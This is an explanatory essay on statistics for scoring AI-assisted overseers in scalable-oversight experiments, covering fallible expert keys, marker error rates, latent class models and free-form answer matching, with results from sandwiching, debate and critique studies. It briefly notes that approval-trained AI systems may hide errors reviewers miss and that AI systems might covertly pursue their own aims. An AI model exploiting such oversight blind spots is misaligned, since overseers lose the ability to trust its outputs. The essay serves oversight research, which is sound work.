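# Scoring AI-assisted overseers on open-ended answers: what can stand in for a categorical truth

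## What do the standard corrections assume about the truth?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where they may know more, or work better, than the people who check them. Researchers study it in experiments where they give a person a hard task and an AI system to help with it, then count how often the person reaches the right answer. They call the person, or the person together with the AI system, the overseer, and they want to know the overseer's accuracy.

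An expert usually decides which answers are right, but experts make mistakes too. An overseer who disagrees with the expert may be wrong or may have avoided the expert's mistake, and a raw score counts both against the overseer. Statisticians who evaluate medical tests have long had the same problem, because the procedure used to establish who is ill is itself fallible. They have worked out corrections, most of them a few lines of algebra, which work when the truth about each item is one of a few fixed categories, such as ill or healthy.

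*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind. Its design, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and called sandwiching, requires an AI model that is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result only at the end. The experiment used four-option questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions up to professional level. Four participants averaged 57.2% on their own and 75.4% when they could chat with the model. The model also scored 57.2% when asked each question directly.

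The experiment used MMLU's existing answer key in place of live experts, so each of those percentages is a rate of agreement with the key. The table of results also gives 90% for experts, but this is a published guess at what a committee of experts would score, not a measurement from the experiment. If the people who wrote a key were right 90% of the time, what would a score of 75% against their key mean?

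In diagnostic testing, sensitivity is the probability that a test is positive for a patient who has the disease, and specificity is the probability that it is negative for a patient who does not. Here they are the probabilities of accepting a correct answer and of rejecting an incorrect one. To measure either, a researcher needs verdicts to treat as true, called gold labels. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, distinguish the reference standard, which is whatever benchmark a study uses, from the gold standard, which never errs. People often confuse the two. Walter and Irwig point out that treating a senior clinician's diagnoses as always right biases the error rates of everyone else, though they acknowledge that the assumption is tempting, at least when the clinician is compared with students.

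The last term is conditional independence. Two raters are conditionally independent if, once you know an item's true category, knowing one rater's verdict doesn't help you predict the other's. Two good raters can still agree on most items, because both are usually right, but they can't err on the same items more often than chance would produce.

### Agreement with a fallible key

Take questions with two possible answers. The overseer is right with probability a, the expert with probability e, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since with two options there is only one wrong answer to give. The rate of agreement is therefore

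g = ae + (1 − a)(1 − e).

Solving for the overseer's accuracy gives

a = (g + e − 1) / (2e − 1).

With e = 0.9 and an observed agreement of 0.74, the numerator is 0.64 and the denominator is 0.8, so a = 0.80 and the raw score was six points too low. The overseer and the expert disagree on 26 of every 100 questions. The overseer is wrong on 18 of those and the expert on 8.

The error matters more for comparisons than for single scores. If an unaided overseer has a true accuracy of 0.60, the same key yields an agreement of 0.58. A true gain of 20 points from AI assistance is then measured as 16, because the fallible key shrinks every difference by the factor 2e − 1. The ranking of the two conditions stays the same. At e = 0.5 the factor is zero, and agreement with the key carries no information about the overseer.

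The independence assumption is the main concern. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and both the overseer and the expert always get them right. On the hard half, the overseer is right 60% of the time and the expert 80%, and their errors there are independent. Their overall accuracies are again 0.80 and 0.90. They agree on all of the easy questions and 56% of the hard ones, so their overall agreement is 0.78, which the formula turns into an estimate of 0.85 for the overseer's accuracy. The uncorrected score was two points too low, and the corrected one is five points too high. This happens even though neither party copied the other, because both found the same questions hard.

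One alternative, having a second expert recheck only the disagreements, is known in medical research as discrepant analysis, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists generally advise against it. The first example, where errors were independent, shows why. The overseer and the expert are both wrong on 2% of questions, and because they agree on those, nobody rechecks them. Even a second expert who never errs would settle the 26% of disagreements and give the overseer a score of 0.82. One who is right nine times in ten would give it 0.83. The procedure also lets the overseer's own answers determine which parts of the key are rechecked.

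### Correcting a marker's verdicts

The agreement formula gives the expert a single accuracy, whichever answer is right. Often the two kinds of error differ. Let a marker, which may be a person or a model, read each of the overseer's answers and accept or reject it. Write p for the true share of correct answers, which is the overseer's accuracy, and q for the share that the marker accepts. The marker accepts some correct answers and also lets some incorrect ones through, so

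q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Collecting the terms in p gives q = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity), and hence

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced for disease surveys. The paper showed that the proportion of positive tests is a bad estimate of the proportion of people who are ill. If a marker with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 accepts 62% of an overseer's answers, the estimate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.60. The 62 accepted answers in every hundred are then 54 of the 60 correct ones and 8 of the 40 incorrect ones.

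The agreement formula is a special case of the formula based on a marker's sensitivity and specificity. Comparison with the expert's key acts as a marker that accepts an answer when it matches the key. On a two-option question, the overseer's answer matches the key with probability e if it is right and differs from the key with probability e if it is wrong. Setting both sensitivity and specificity to e therefore gives the agreement formula. The equivalence fails with four options, as in MMLU, because the overseer and the expert can choose different wrong answers.

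In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues show how much the correction can change an estimate. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. With those values, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. When so few people are infected, a false-positive rate of 3% produces more false positives than true ones. The specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive, so the correction is very uncertain.

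Edwards and colleagues also describe when the estimator fails. If sensitivity equals 1 − specificity, the marker accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often and the denominator is zero. The estimator can also return impossible values. A marker with the rates above should accept between 20% and 90% of any set of answers, and if it accepts 93%, the formula returns an accuracy of 1.04. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it means the assumed error rates do not hold for those answers.

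That last condition is the hard one to meet. The rates have to carry over from the answers on which they were measured to the answers in the study, and for a comparison they have to hold in each group. Suppose that AI assistance leaves accuracy at 0.60 but makes wrong answers read better, so that the marker's specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.65 on assisted answers. The marker then accepts 68% of them. Correcting with the old specificity gives the assisted group an accuracy of 0.69, a false gain of nine points. Edwards and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the rates separately in each group, which in an oversight experiment requires gold labels for both assisted and unassisted answers.

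### Error rates without gold labels

Gold labels bring back the original problem if fallible experts supply them, because the marker's measured sensitivity and specificity are then wrong too. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) derive the size of the error in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. Their example uses values typical of infectious diseases but applies directly to answers. Suppose one answer in ten is correct, the marker has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, and the expert accepts 60% of the correct answers and 5% of the incorrect ones.

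In a thousand answers the expert then accepts 60 that are correct and 45 that are not. The marker accepts 54 of the correct ones and 4.5 of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 58.5 / 105, or 0.56, when it is really 0.9. Its apparent specificity falls less, to 0.86. As long as errors are independent and the marker is better than chance, an imperfect reference can only make the marker look worse. When the marker and expert share errors, the marker can look better than it is, and Subtil and colleagues show the two effects partly cancelling.

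Latent class models use no gold labels. They treat each item's true category as unobserved and estimate every rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement among raters.

Counting the observed numbers and the unknowns helps show why tests' error rates can be estimated without knowing who is actually ill. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, considered two tests given to the same people in two populations. Each population yields a table of four outcomes (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement). The four shares sum to one, so only three are free to vary, which gives six observed numbers across the two populations. There are also six unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each test, and the share of ill people in each population. The equations have a solution if the tests have the same error rates in both populations, their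 errors are independent, and the disease is more common in one population than in the other.

Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the standard test misses 3.4% of cases and the new one 3.1%. A study of 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis had found similar rates, 3.0% and 3.3%. This agreement was slightly lucky, because both tests look for a reaction in the skin of the arm, while Hui and Walter say that independent errors are reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The comparison covers only missed cases, so nothing outside the model supports the false-positive rates.

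An oversight experiment could copy the design by using two sets of questions that the AI system answers correctly at different rates. The obvious way to get such sets is to make one harder than the other, but harder questions also change the raters' error rates, which the method requires to be the same for both sets.

A third rater removes the need for a second population. Let three raters each accept (1) or reject (0) every item, let π be the share of items that are truly correct, and write Se₁ and Sp₁ for the first rater's sensitivity and specificity, and so on. Under conditional independence, the probability that raters 1 and 2 accept an item and rater 3 rejects it is

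P(1,1,0) = π · Se₁ · Se₂ · (1 − Se₃) + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp₁) · (1 − Sp₂) · Sp₃.

The first term covers correct items and the second incorrect ones. There are eight such patterns, each with its own formula of this shape. The likelihood of a whole data set is the product of the eight probabilities, each raised to the number of items that show its pattern:

L = P(1,1,1)^n₁₁₁ × P(1,1,0)^n₁₁₀ × … × P(0,0,0)^n₀₀₀.

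The eight shares sum to one, so the data contain seven free numbers, and there are seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and π.

The covariances between pairs of raters show where the information sits. The covariance of two raters is the share of items that both accept, minus the product of the shares that each accepts. Within the correct items the two verdicts are independent, and within the incorrect items too, so they can only move together because both raters respond to the truth. How strongly a rater responds is the difference between the rate at which he accepts correct items and the rate at which he accepts incorrect ones. That difference is J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's index, and it runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect rater. It follows that

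cov(1,2) = π(1 − π) J₁J₂,

and likewise for the other pairs. Three covariances, three unknown J's.

Suppose half of the items are correct, so that π(1 − π) = 0.25, and the covariances are 0.12 for raters 1 and 2, 0.10 for raters 1 and 3, and 0.075 for raters 2 and 3. Dividing by 0.25 gives J₁J₂ = 0.48, J₁J₃ = 0.40 and J₂J₃ = 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels J₂ and J₃, leaving J₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. This gives J₁ = 0.8, and then J₂ = 0.6 and J₃ = 0.5, without anyone looking at the correct answer to any item.

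A covariance determines only the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Calculating each one also requires the share of items the rater accepts, because sensitivity = (share accepted) + (1 − π)J. If rater 1 accepts half of all items, his sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. If he accepts 55%, they are 0.95 and 0.85.

The example took π as given. When π is unknown, we can find it using the covariance of all three raters at once, which equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)J₁J₂J₃. This is zero when exactly half of the items are correct and positive when fewer are. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) uses the same combination of pairwise and three-way covariances to estimate the accuracy of machine-learning classifiers. The data would look exactly the same if every correct item were relabeled as incorrect and each good rater became an equally bad one. Hui and Walter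 rule out this mirror image by assuming that the standard test is better than chance, and some outside assumption of this sort is unavoidable.

Independence matters even more here than it did in the agreement formula, because it is the only reason to read a covariance as a sign of accuracy. Suppose raters 1 and 2 share some errors, perhaps because both rely on the same language model, and this raises their covariance from 0.12 to 0.15. With π still taken as one half, the same arithmetic gives J₁ = 0.89, J₂ = 0.67 and J₃ = 0.45, which overestimates the accuracy of the two raters who share errors and underestimates that of the third. Pepe and Janes derived closed-form estimates in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) that make the dependence on the assumption explicit, and they write that the estimators "clearly have no basis when it fails".

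The data can't reveal a wrong assumption either, because seven numbers and seven unknowns leave nothing to test the fit against. Adding raters is of limited help. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which latent class models with different patterns of dependence all fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. To choose among such models, a researcher has to know something about how the raters work.

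Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already dealt with more than two categories. Their subject was the patient record, where several observers may classify the same symptom differently and the true answer is not available. In the notation of Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, there are K categories, and category k has prevalence πₖ. Each rater j has an error matrix, a table whose entry θ(j, k, k′) is the probability that the rater answers k′ when the truth is k. For one item with ratings y₁, y₂ and so on, the likelihood is

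the sum over k of πₖ × θ(1, k, y₁) × θ(2, k, y₂) × …,

and the likelihood of the data is the product over all items. With K = 2 this is the model of Hui and Walter, and the error matrix holds just the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements. With four categories each rater has twelve free error rates.

The EM algorithm in Dawid and Skene's title starts from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each rater's error matrix. It then uses the matrices to recompute the probability that each item belongs to each category, giving more weight to raters who now appear reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call it "a slow but sure way" to the maximum of the likelihood. It returns probabilities for each item's true category along with the raters' error rates, which is a large part of its appeal to anyone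 with many cheap ratings and no answer key.

### The four assumptions

The categories must be fixed and known in advance, and each must mean the same thing for every item. "Correct" and "incorrect" meet these requirements. Option C, however, means something different on a law question than on a chemistry question, so even a multiple-choice exam fits Dawid and Skene's model only if a rater's errors follow the same pattern whatever the question is about.

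The standard corrections assume that each item has exactly one true category. Pullin and colleagues caution that one can estimate an item's true class only so far as it is "meaningful and well-defined". When two answers are both defensible, the corrections will treat one of them as someone's error.

The standard corrections assume that error rates are constant within a category, so a rater is as likely to reject a correct answer to the hardest question as to the easiest. Models in which items also vary along a continuous scale can relax this assumption, but they require assumptions about the scale.

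The standard corrections also assume that errors are conditionally independent given the truth. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why medical tests fail this condition: they measure the same substance, or they all do better on severe cases. The first reason applies to an overseer and a marker who consult the same AI system, and the second to any two raters who find the same questions hard.

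## What changes when overseers give free-form answers?

An experimenter who scores an overseer can ask "what is the answer to this question?" or "is this overseer's answer correct?". With two options, one hidden variable determines the answer to both. If the overseer chose A, their answer is correct if the right option is A and incorrect if it is B. This is why the formula for agreement with an expert turned out to be a special case of the formula for a marker's verdicts.

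With four options, learning that an overseer wrongly chose A doesn't identify the right answer, because three candidates remain. When overseers write free-form answers, learning that one is wrong rules out only that answer and leaves every other possible answer open.

Free-form answers have an unbounded set of possible values, and the set differs from question to question. Dawid and Skene's model estimates how often a rater answers k′ when the truth is k, which requires many items whose truth is k. If one question is why a program crashes on an empty file and the next is which drug explains a patient's rash, the two have no possible answers in common. Each row of the error matrix would then describe a single question, which is too little data to estimate it.

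A free-form answer is either correct or incorrect, and "correct" means the same thing for every question. The corrections for binary truth therefore still apply, but to answers instead of questions. Three people who answer a multiple-choice question give three ratings of one item, and a latent class model can use the pattern of their agreement. If they write free-form answers, each answer is a separate item with its own truth value, and it has no ratings until a marker reads it. The expert's answer is another such item, and the overseer can give a quite different answer that is also correct.

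### Coverage and collision

For a question x, let C(x) be the set of correct answers. These may be one answer in many wordings, or answers that say different things. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses an example of the second case, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver has to assign true or false to each letter in a formula so that every clause holds, and many formulas have several solutions. A short program can check any proposed solution against the clauses, without a reference answer.

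Suppose a formula has five solutions and the expert wrote down one of them. An overseer who always finds a solution, and is equally likely to find any of the five, will match the expert one time in five.

Two answers are equivalent if they say the same thing in the context of the question. Coverage is the probability that a correct answer is equivalent to a correct reference answer. It is 0.2 in the puzzle. A collision occurs when two wrong answers are equivalent, and the collision rate is the probability that two wrong answers collide.

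Write c for coverage and r for the collision rate, and keep a and e for the accuracies of the overseer and the expert. If their errors are independent and the marker judges equivalence perfectly, the rate of agreement is

g = c·a·e + r·(1 − a)(1 − e).

Two-option questions have c = 1 and r = 1, which gives the earlier agreement formula. Four-option questions with evenly spread mistakes have c = 1 and r = 1/3. In free text, r is often close to zero because there are many ways to be wrong, but it can rise if a misconception is common or if an AI system gave the overseer and the expert the same bad advice.

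In the earlier example, a = 0.8 and e = 0.9. Both are right on 72% of questions and both are wrong on 2%, so with two options they agree on 74%. If wrong answers never match, agreement falls to 0.72, and the two-option formula gives (0.72 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.775, a modest error. If, in addition, coverage is 0.8, agreement falls to 0.576 and the formula gives 0.595, although the overseer's true accuracy is still 0.8.

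With no collisions, the new formula can be inverted to a = g / (c·e), and 0.576 / (0.8 × 0.9) gives back the accuracy of 0.8. But this requires knowing the coverage, c. Matches with the reference determine only the product of accuracy and coverage, here 0.64, so an overseer with an accuracy of 0.64 and full coverage would produce the same rate of agreement.

This can also distort comparisons between overseers. Suppose an unaided overseer has an accuracy of 0.6 and a coverage of 0.8, which makes agreement 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. AI assistance raises accuracy to 0.8, but it also leads the overseer to correct answers that the expert hadn't thought of, so coverage drops to 0.6. Agreement is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.432, the same as before, even though accuracy rose by 20 points. With two options and independent errors, a fallible key could shrink the gain but would hide it completely only if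 the expert was guessing.

### Experts who can only rule an option out

One way to use weaker experts is to ask them only which answers are wrong. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the example of a cardiologist who may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. They call such a verdict a complementary label.

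Their method takes questions with K listed options, each in the field of one specialist. The experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the option in that field. If the specialist says no, that option is out, and because the choice was random it is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. A correct answer always avoids the excluded option. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). If w is the share of answers that avoid it, then

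a = (K − 1)w − (K − 2).

With K = 4 options and w = 0.9, the accuracy a is 0.7, and none of the specialists had to know the right answer. But by Yin and colleagues' variance formula, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/a complementary labels, or about 3.9 here, to match the precision of one ordinary label.

That number grows with the length of the list. With a hundred options and the same accuracy it is 141, because excluding one option in a hundred gives very little information. Free-form answers have no list, so there is no K and nothing to draw at random. An experimenter could restore a list by sorting diagnoses by specialty, but the score would then measure only whether the overseer chose the right specialty. An overseer who confused one heart disease with another would not be penalized.

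A specialist who reads the overseer's own answer and calls it wrong is instead doing the marker's job. If the specialist is right, that verdict settles whether the answer is correct.

### Listed options in sandwiching and debate

The sandwiching proposal did not require multiple-choice questions. Cotra's example was a group of people without medical training trying to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. Bowman and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions so that an existing answer key could replace the experts. They describe this as a deliberate relaxation that simplifies the experiment and narrows its conclusions.

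Besides exam questions, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Across the two tasks, people with the model's help scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. On each task, the researchers left out a fifth participant who outscored the model unaided, because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply. The results therefore apply to overseers who start out knowing less than the model.

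Debate experiments also supplied the answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before an overseer, called the judge. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The prompts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) give each debater one of two ready-made answers to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) does the same, with weaker language models as judges.

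*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes such experiments as showing that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* adds that such a consultant is probably easy to beat. In that study, debate was not significantly better than letting the judge answer without access to the source article.

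When the experimenter supplies one right answer and one wrong one, this guarantees that exactly one debater is right, and the judge's choice can go straight into the agreement formula. Without that guarantee, both debaters may be wrong, or both may be right in different ways, so choosing the better case doesn't establish that the answer is correct. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the overseer of an AI system in everyday use is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. That person usually has no list of options, so they can't find the right answer by elimination.

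### What the open-ended experiments marked

In the main experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labelers received a summary of one aspect of a passage and wrote as many criticisms of it as they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from a language model. When the summaries were written by the same model, labelers working alone criticised 54% of them and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Labelers who saw the critiques criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

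The assisted labelers could have been more critical without being more accurate, because nobody had a list of the true flaws and they might have accepted criticisms that were plausible but wrong. To check, Saunders and colleagues had labelers write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, along with the criticism that would expose it. The writer of each summary then judged the other labelers' criticisms. Assisted labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time and unassisted labelers 27% (both ±5 points). The writers judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers' criticisms.

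The last pair of figures is some evidence that assistance did not simply make people accept more bad criticisms, though this evidence depends on the writers' judgement. Saunders and colleagues' agreement rate comes from a different task, in which labelers chose the better of two summaries or two critiques. They agreed about 75% of the time on both. If every comparison had a right answer and the labelers erred independently and equally often, each would be right about 85% of the time, because 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75. If they shared errors, their accuracy could be lower.

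*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the planted-flaw method to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers then collected critiques of these programs from people, from ChatGPT and from CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model they had trained to criticise code. Contractors who did not know the source of each critique rated it on seven-point scales for whether it caught the described bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it made up problems, and how good it was overall.

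The contractors agreed with each other much more on whether a critique caught the described bug than on the other points. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to the question being more objective. The contractors had a description of the bug, but nobody can tell whether a critique missed a severe problem without knowing every severe problem in the program.

A planted bug supplies a gold label only for that bug. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe than those contractors found in ordinary ChatGPT code, and CriticGPT learned to overlook kinds of errors that were rare among them. Its catch rate on planted bugs is therefore a poor guide to how well it catches natural ones. On programs with natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, although the model also reported more nonexistent problems than people did.

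McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out. A persuasive but false critique may also convince a contractor.

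In one further experiment, McAleese and colleagues went back to a choice between two options so that the correct answer would not rest on anyone's opinion. They paired a program that passed a set of automatic tests with one that failed, though such tests have flaws too, and gave contractors 20 minutes to say which was correct without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they sampled very many programs to find hard pairs but spent too little computation on the critiques.

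Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, worked with longer documents. Their system helps people without technical training specify a website. It splits the job into small questions, which the user answers by choosing or ranking options, and an AI model then writes a requirements document. For each test case, a language model composed a hidden target document from a real website to represent what the user wants. A language model turned the target into a list of requirements, and another, Qwen3-235B, judged how many the new document met. With GPT-5 writing the documents, the average score was 0.670 using the system and 0.503 after an ordinary conversation.

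To check the marking, Zhou and colleagues compared three language models on 80 tasks and found pairwise agreement rates of 0.874 to 0.901, though the three may well make the same mistakes. Human annotators called only 0.5% of the requirements unreasonable, which is reassuring about the lists but doesn't check the verdicts. Most of the overseers were also models. DeepSeek-R1 played the user, and on test questions where human annotators agreed with each other, it gave their answer 68% of the time. One real non-expert worked through ten cases.

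Coverage is also a problem here. In one published case, a user wanted a tool to monitor how quickly a website loads. The document lost a mark for leaving out a command-line version, which the target included, even though a good tool might not have one.

### Tasks without a clear standard

So far every answer has been either correct or incorrect, even if nobody in the experiment knew which. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that some research tasks are not like this. They are concerned with plans to have AI agents do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. They contrast crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on correct answers, with fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying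 whether a picture contains a bus. Others, such as judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, are also prone to systematic errors of human judgement.

Without a standard for correctness, the set C(x) has no definite boundary, and the overseer's accuracy is undefined. When a standard exists but experts reliably misjudge it, accuracy is well defined, but the experts will agree on wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues' historical example, the luminiferous aether, illustrates the second problem. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that this medium carried light, so a panel of them in 1880 would probably have agreed that the right answer was wrong.

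A better example of the first problem is the final product of the research they describe, an estimate of the probability that a new AI system is not covertly pursuing its own aims. If an overseer answers 97% and the system proves harmless, that outcome doesn't make the answer correct or incorrect. Only a long series of such estimates can show whether the overseer's probabilities are any good.

Bowkis and colleagues add that training an AI system on human approval concentrates its remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Specificity measured on ordinary wrong answers would then overstate how often a marker rejects the wrong answers that matter most.

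The best reply comes from the same paper's suggestions for further research. Experimenters can choose tasks that specialists judge well and non-specialists judge badly, an approach called sandwiching. They can also use finished research problems whose results the experimenter knows but which appeared too late to be in the AI system's training data. Or they can split a hard judgement into easier ones, which helps as long as people judge the parts better than the whole.

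Each has a limit. Specialists can vouch only for tasks they can supervise. A finished project records one successful route, so scoring against it may give no credit for another, which is low coverage again. When a hard judgement is split into parts, some parts will still be fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods don't combine parts well when their uncertainties are correlated. Still, the reply shows that researchers can compare overseers on many open-ended tasks today. Extending the result to tasks that no specialist can judge requires assuming that a method which helps on the first kind will also help on the second.

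When overseers give free-form answers instead of choosing from a list, experimenters can replace the categorical truth in three ways. A marker can judge whether the overseer's answer is equivalent to a reference answer. A marker can also check the answer against separate criteria for a good answer, recording each as met or not met. Or experimenters can rate answers on a continuous scale of quality instead of marking them right or wrong.

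## What errors enter when an answer is matched to an expert's answer?

To score a free-form answer by matching, a marker reads the question, the expert's reference answer and the overseer's answer, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. The experimenter then counts each match as correct. Equivalence depends on the question. For example, 3.1 and 3.14 are equivalent if the question asks for one decimal place, but not if it asks for two.

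The marker's job is fairly easy, because one can tell that two diagnoses name the same disease without knowing what is wrong with the patient. But the score can go wrong in four ways. The marker can reject an equivalent answer, perhaps because the overseer gave a drug's brand name and the expert gave its chemical name. The marker can also accept an answer that is not equivalent. The expert's answer can be wrong, in which case even a perfect marker rejects every correct answer. The expert's answer can also be right but leave out other correct answers, which a perfect marker will reject too.

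### From four errors to two error rates

As before, e is the probability that the reference is right, c is coverage and r is the collision rate. Let s be the marker's sensitivity for equivalence, which is the probability that it accepts an answer equivalent to the reference, and let t be its specificity, which is the probability that it rejects an answer that is not equivalent. The experimenter needs the sensitivity and specificity of the whole procedure for correctness.

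A correct answer is equivalent to the reference only if the reference is right and also covers that answer, which has probability e·c. The marker then accepts it with probability s. Otherwise the two answers are not equivalent, and the marker accepts by mistake with probability 1 − t. So

P(accept, if correct) = e·c·s + (1 − e·c)(1 − t).

A wrong answer can't be equivalent to a right reference. It is equivalent only if the reference is wrong too and the two collide, which has probability (1 − e)·r. So

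P(accept, if wrong) = (1 − e)·r·s + (1 − (1 − e)·r)(1 − t).

The first probability is the procedure's sensitivity, and one minus the second is its specificity. Both can go straight into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

Take e = 0.9, c = 0.9, r = 0.3, s = 0.95 and t = 0.98, which describes a good expert and a very good marker. The procedure accepts 77.3% of correct answers and 4.8% of wrong ones. For an overseer whose true accuracy is 0.80, a hundred answers break down like this:

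| | Answers |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.0 |
| Rejected because the reference is wrong | −8.0 |
| Rejected because the reference omits them | −7.2 |
| Rejected because the marker misses the equivalence | −3.2 |
| Correct but not equivalent, accepted by mistake | +0.3 |
| Wrong, accepted because they collide with a wrong reference | +0.6 |
| Wrong, accepted by the marker's mistake | +0.4 |
| Apparent score | 62.8 |

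The reference accounts for about 15 of the 17 points that the overseer loses. Correcting only for the marker's error rates gives (0.628 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.654, which is a good estimate of the share of answers equivalent to the reference, not the share that are correct. Correcting for the whole procedure, including the reference as well as the marker, gives (0.628 − 0.048) / (0.773 − 0.048) = 0.80.

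Subtracting one acceptance probability from the other gives the Youden index of the whole procedure:

J = (s + t − 1) × (e·c − (1 − e)·r).

The measured difference between two overseers is 0.93 × 0.78 = 0.725 times the true difference, so a true difference of ten points appears as about seven. A better marker can raise only the factor 0.93. An overseer who is never wrong would score only 0.77.

The corrected score is accurate only if the numbers that go into it are, and coverage is the hardest of them to know. If the true coverage were 0.8 and the experimenter assumed 0.9, the corrected score would be 0.71. The formula also assumes that e is independent of the overseer's correctness. In the earlier example where the overseer and the expert found the same questions hard, their accuracies were also 0.80 and 0.90, but the corrected score would be 0.83.

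### Can markers recognize equivalent answers?

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough case for matching in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They begin with the problem that the options in a multiple-choice test can give the answer away. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question. On MMLU-Pro, an extension of MMLU with ten options, it scored 41%, where guessing would give 10%. On MMLU itself, which Bowman and colleagues used in their sandwiching experiment, it scored 39%, against 25% for guessing.

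A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that this practice makes the right option stand out. Efforts to remove such clues have not always worked. The model trained to answer from the options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of an older test, compared with 87% on the original. These scores measure how many questions a model could answer from the options alone, and it may answer fewer that way in practice. Without the training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro.

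Chandak and colleagues therefore took the options away, had models answer in their own words, and gave another model the correct option as a reference for matching. They tested this first on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems for which a rule-based program can compare the final expression with the reference. They used the program's verdicts as the truth and measured each scoring method's agreement with them by Scott's π:

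π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement statistic π is 1 when two methods agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If both methods accept half of the answers, they would agree on 50% by chance, so a π of 0.72 means that they agree on 86% of answers and a π of 0.26 means that they agree on 63%.

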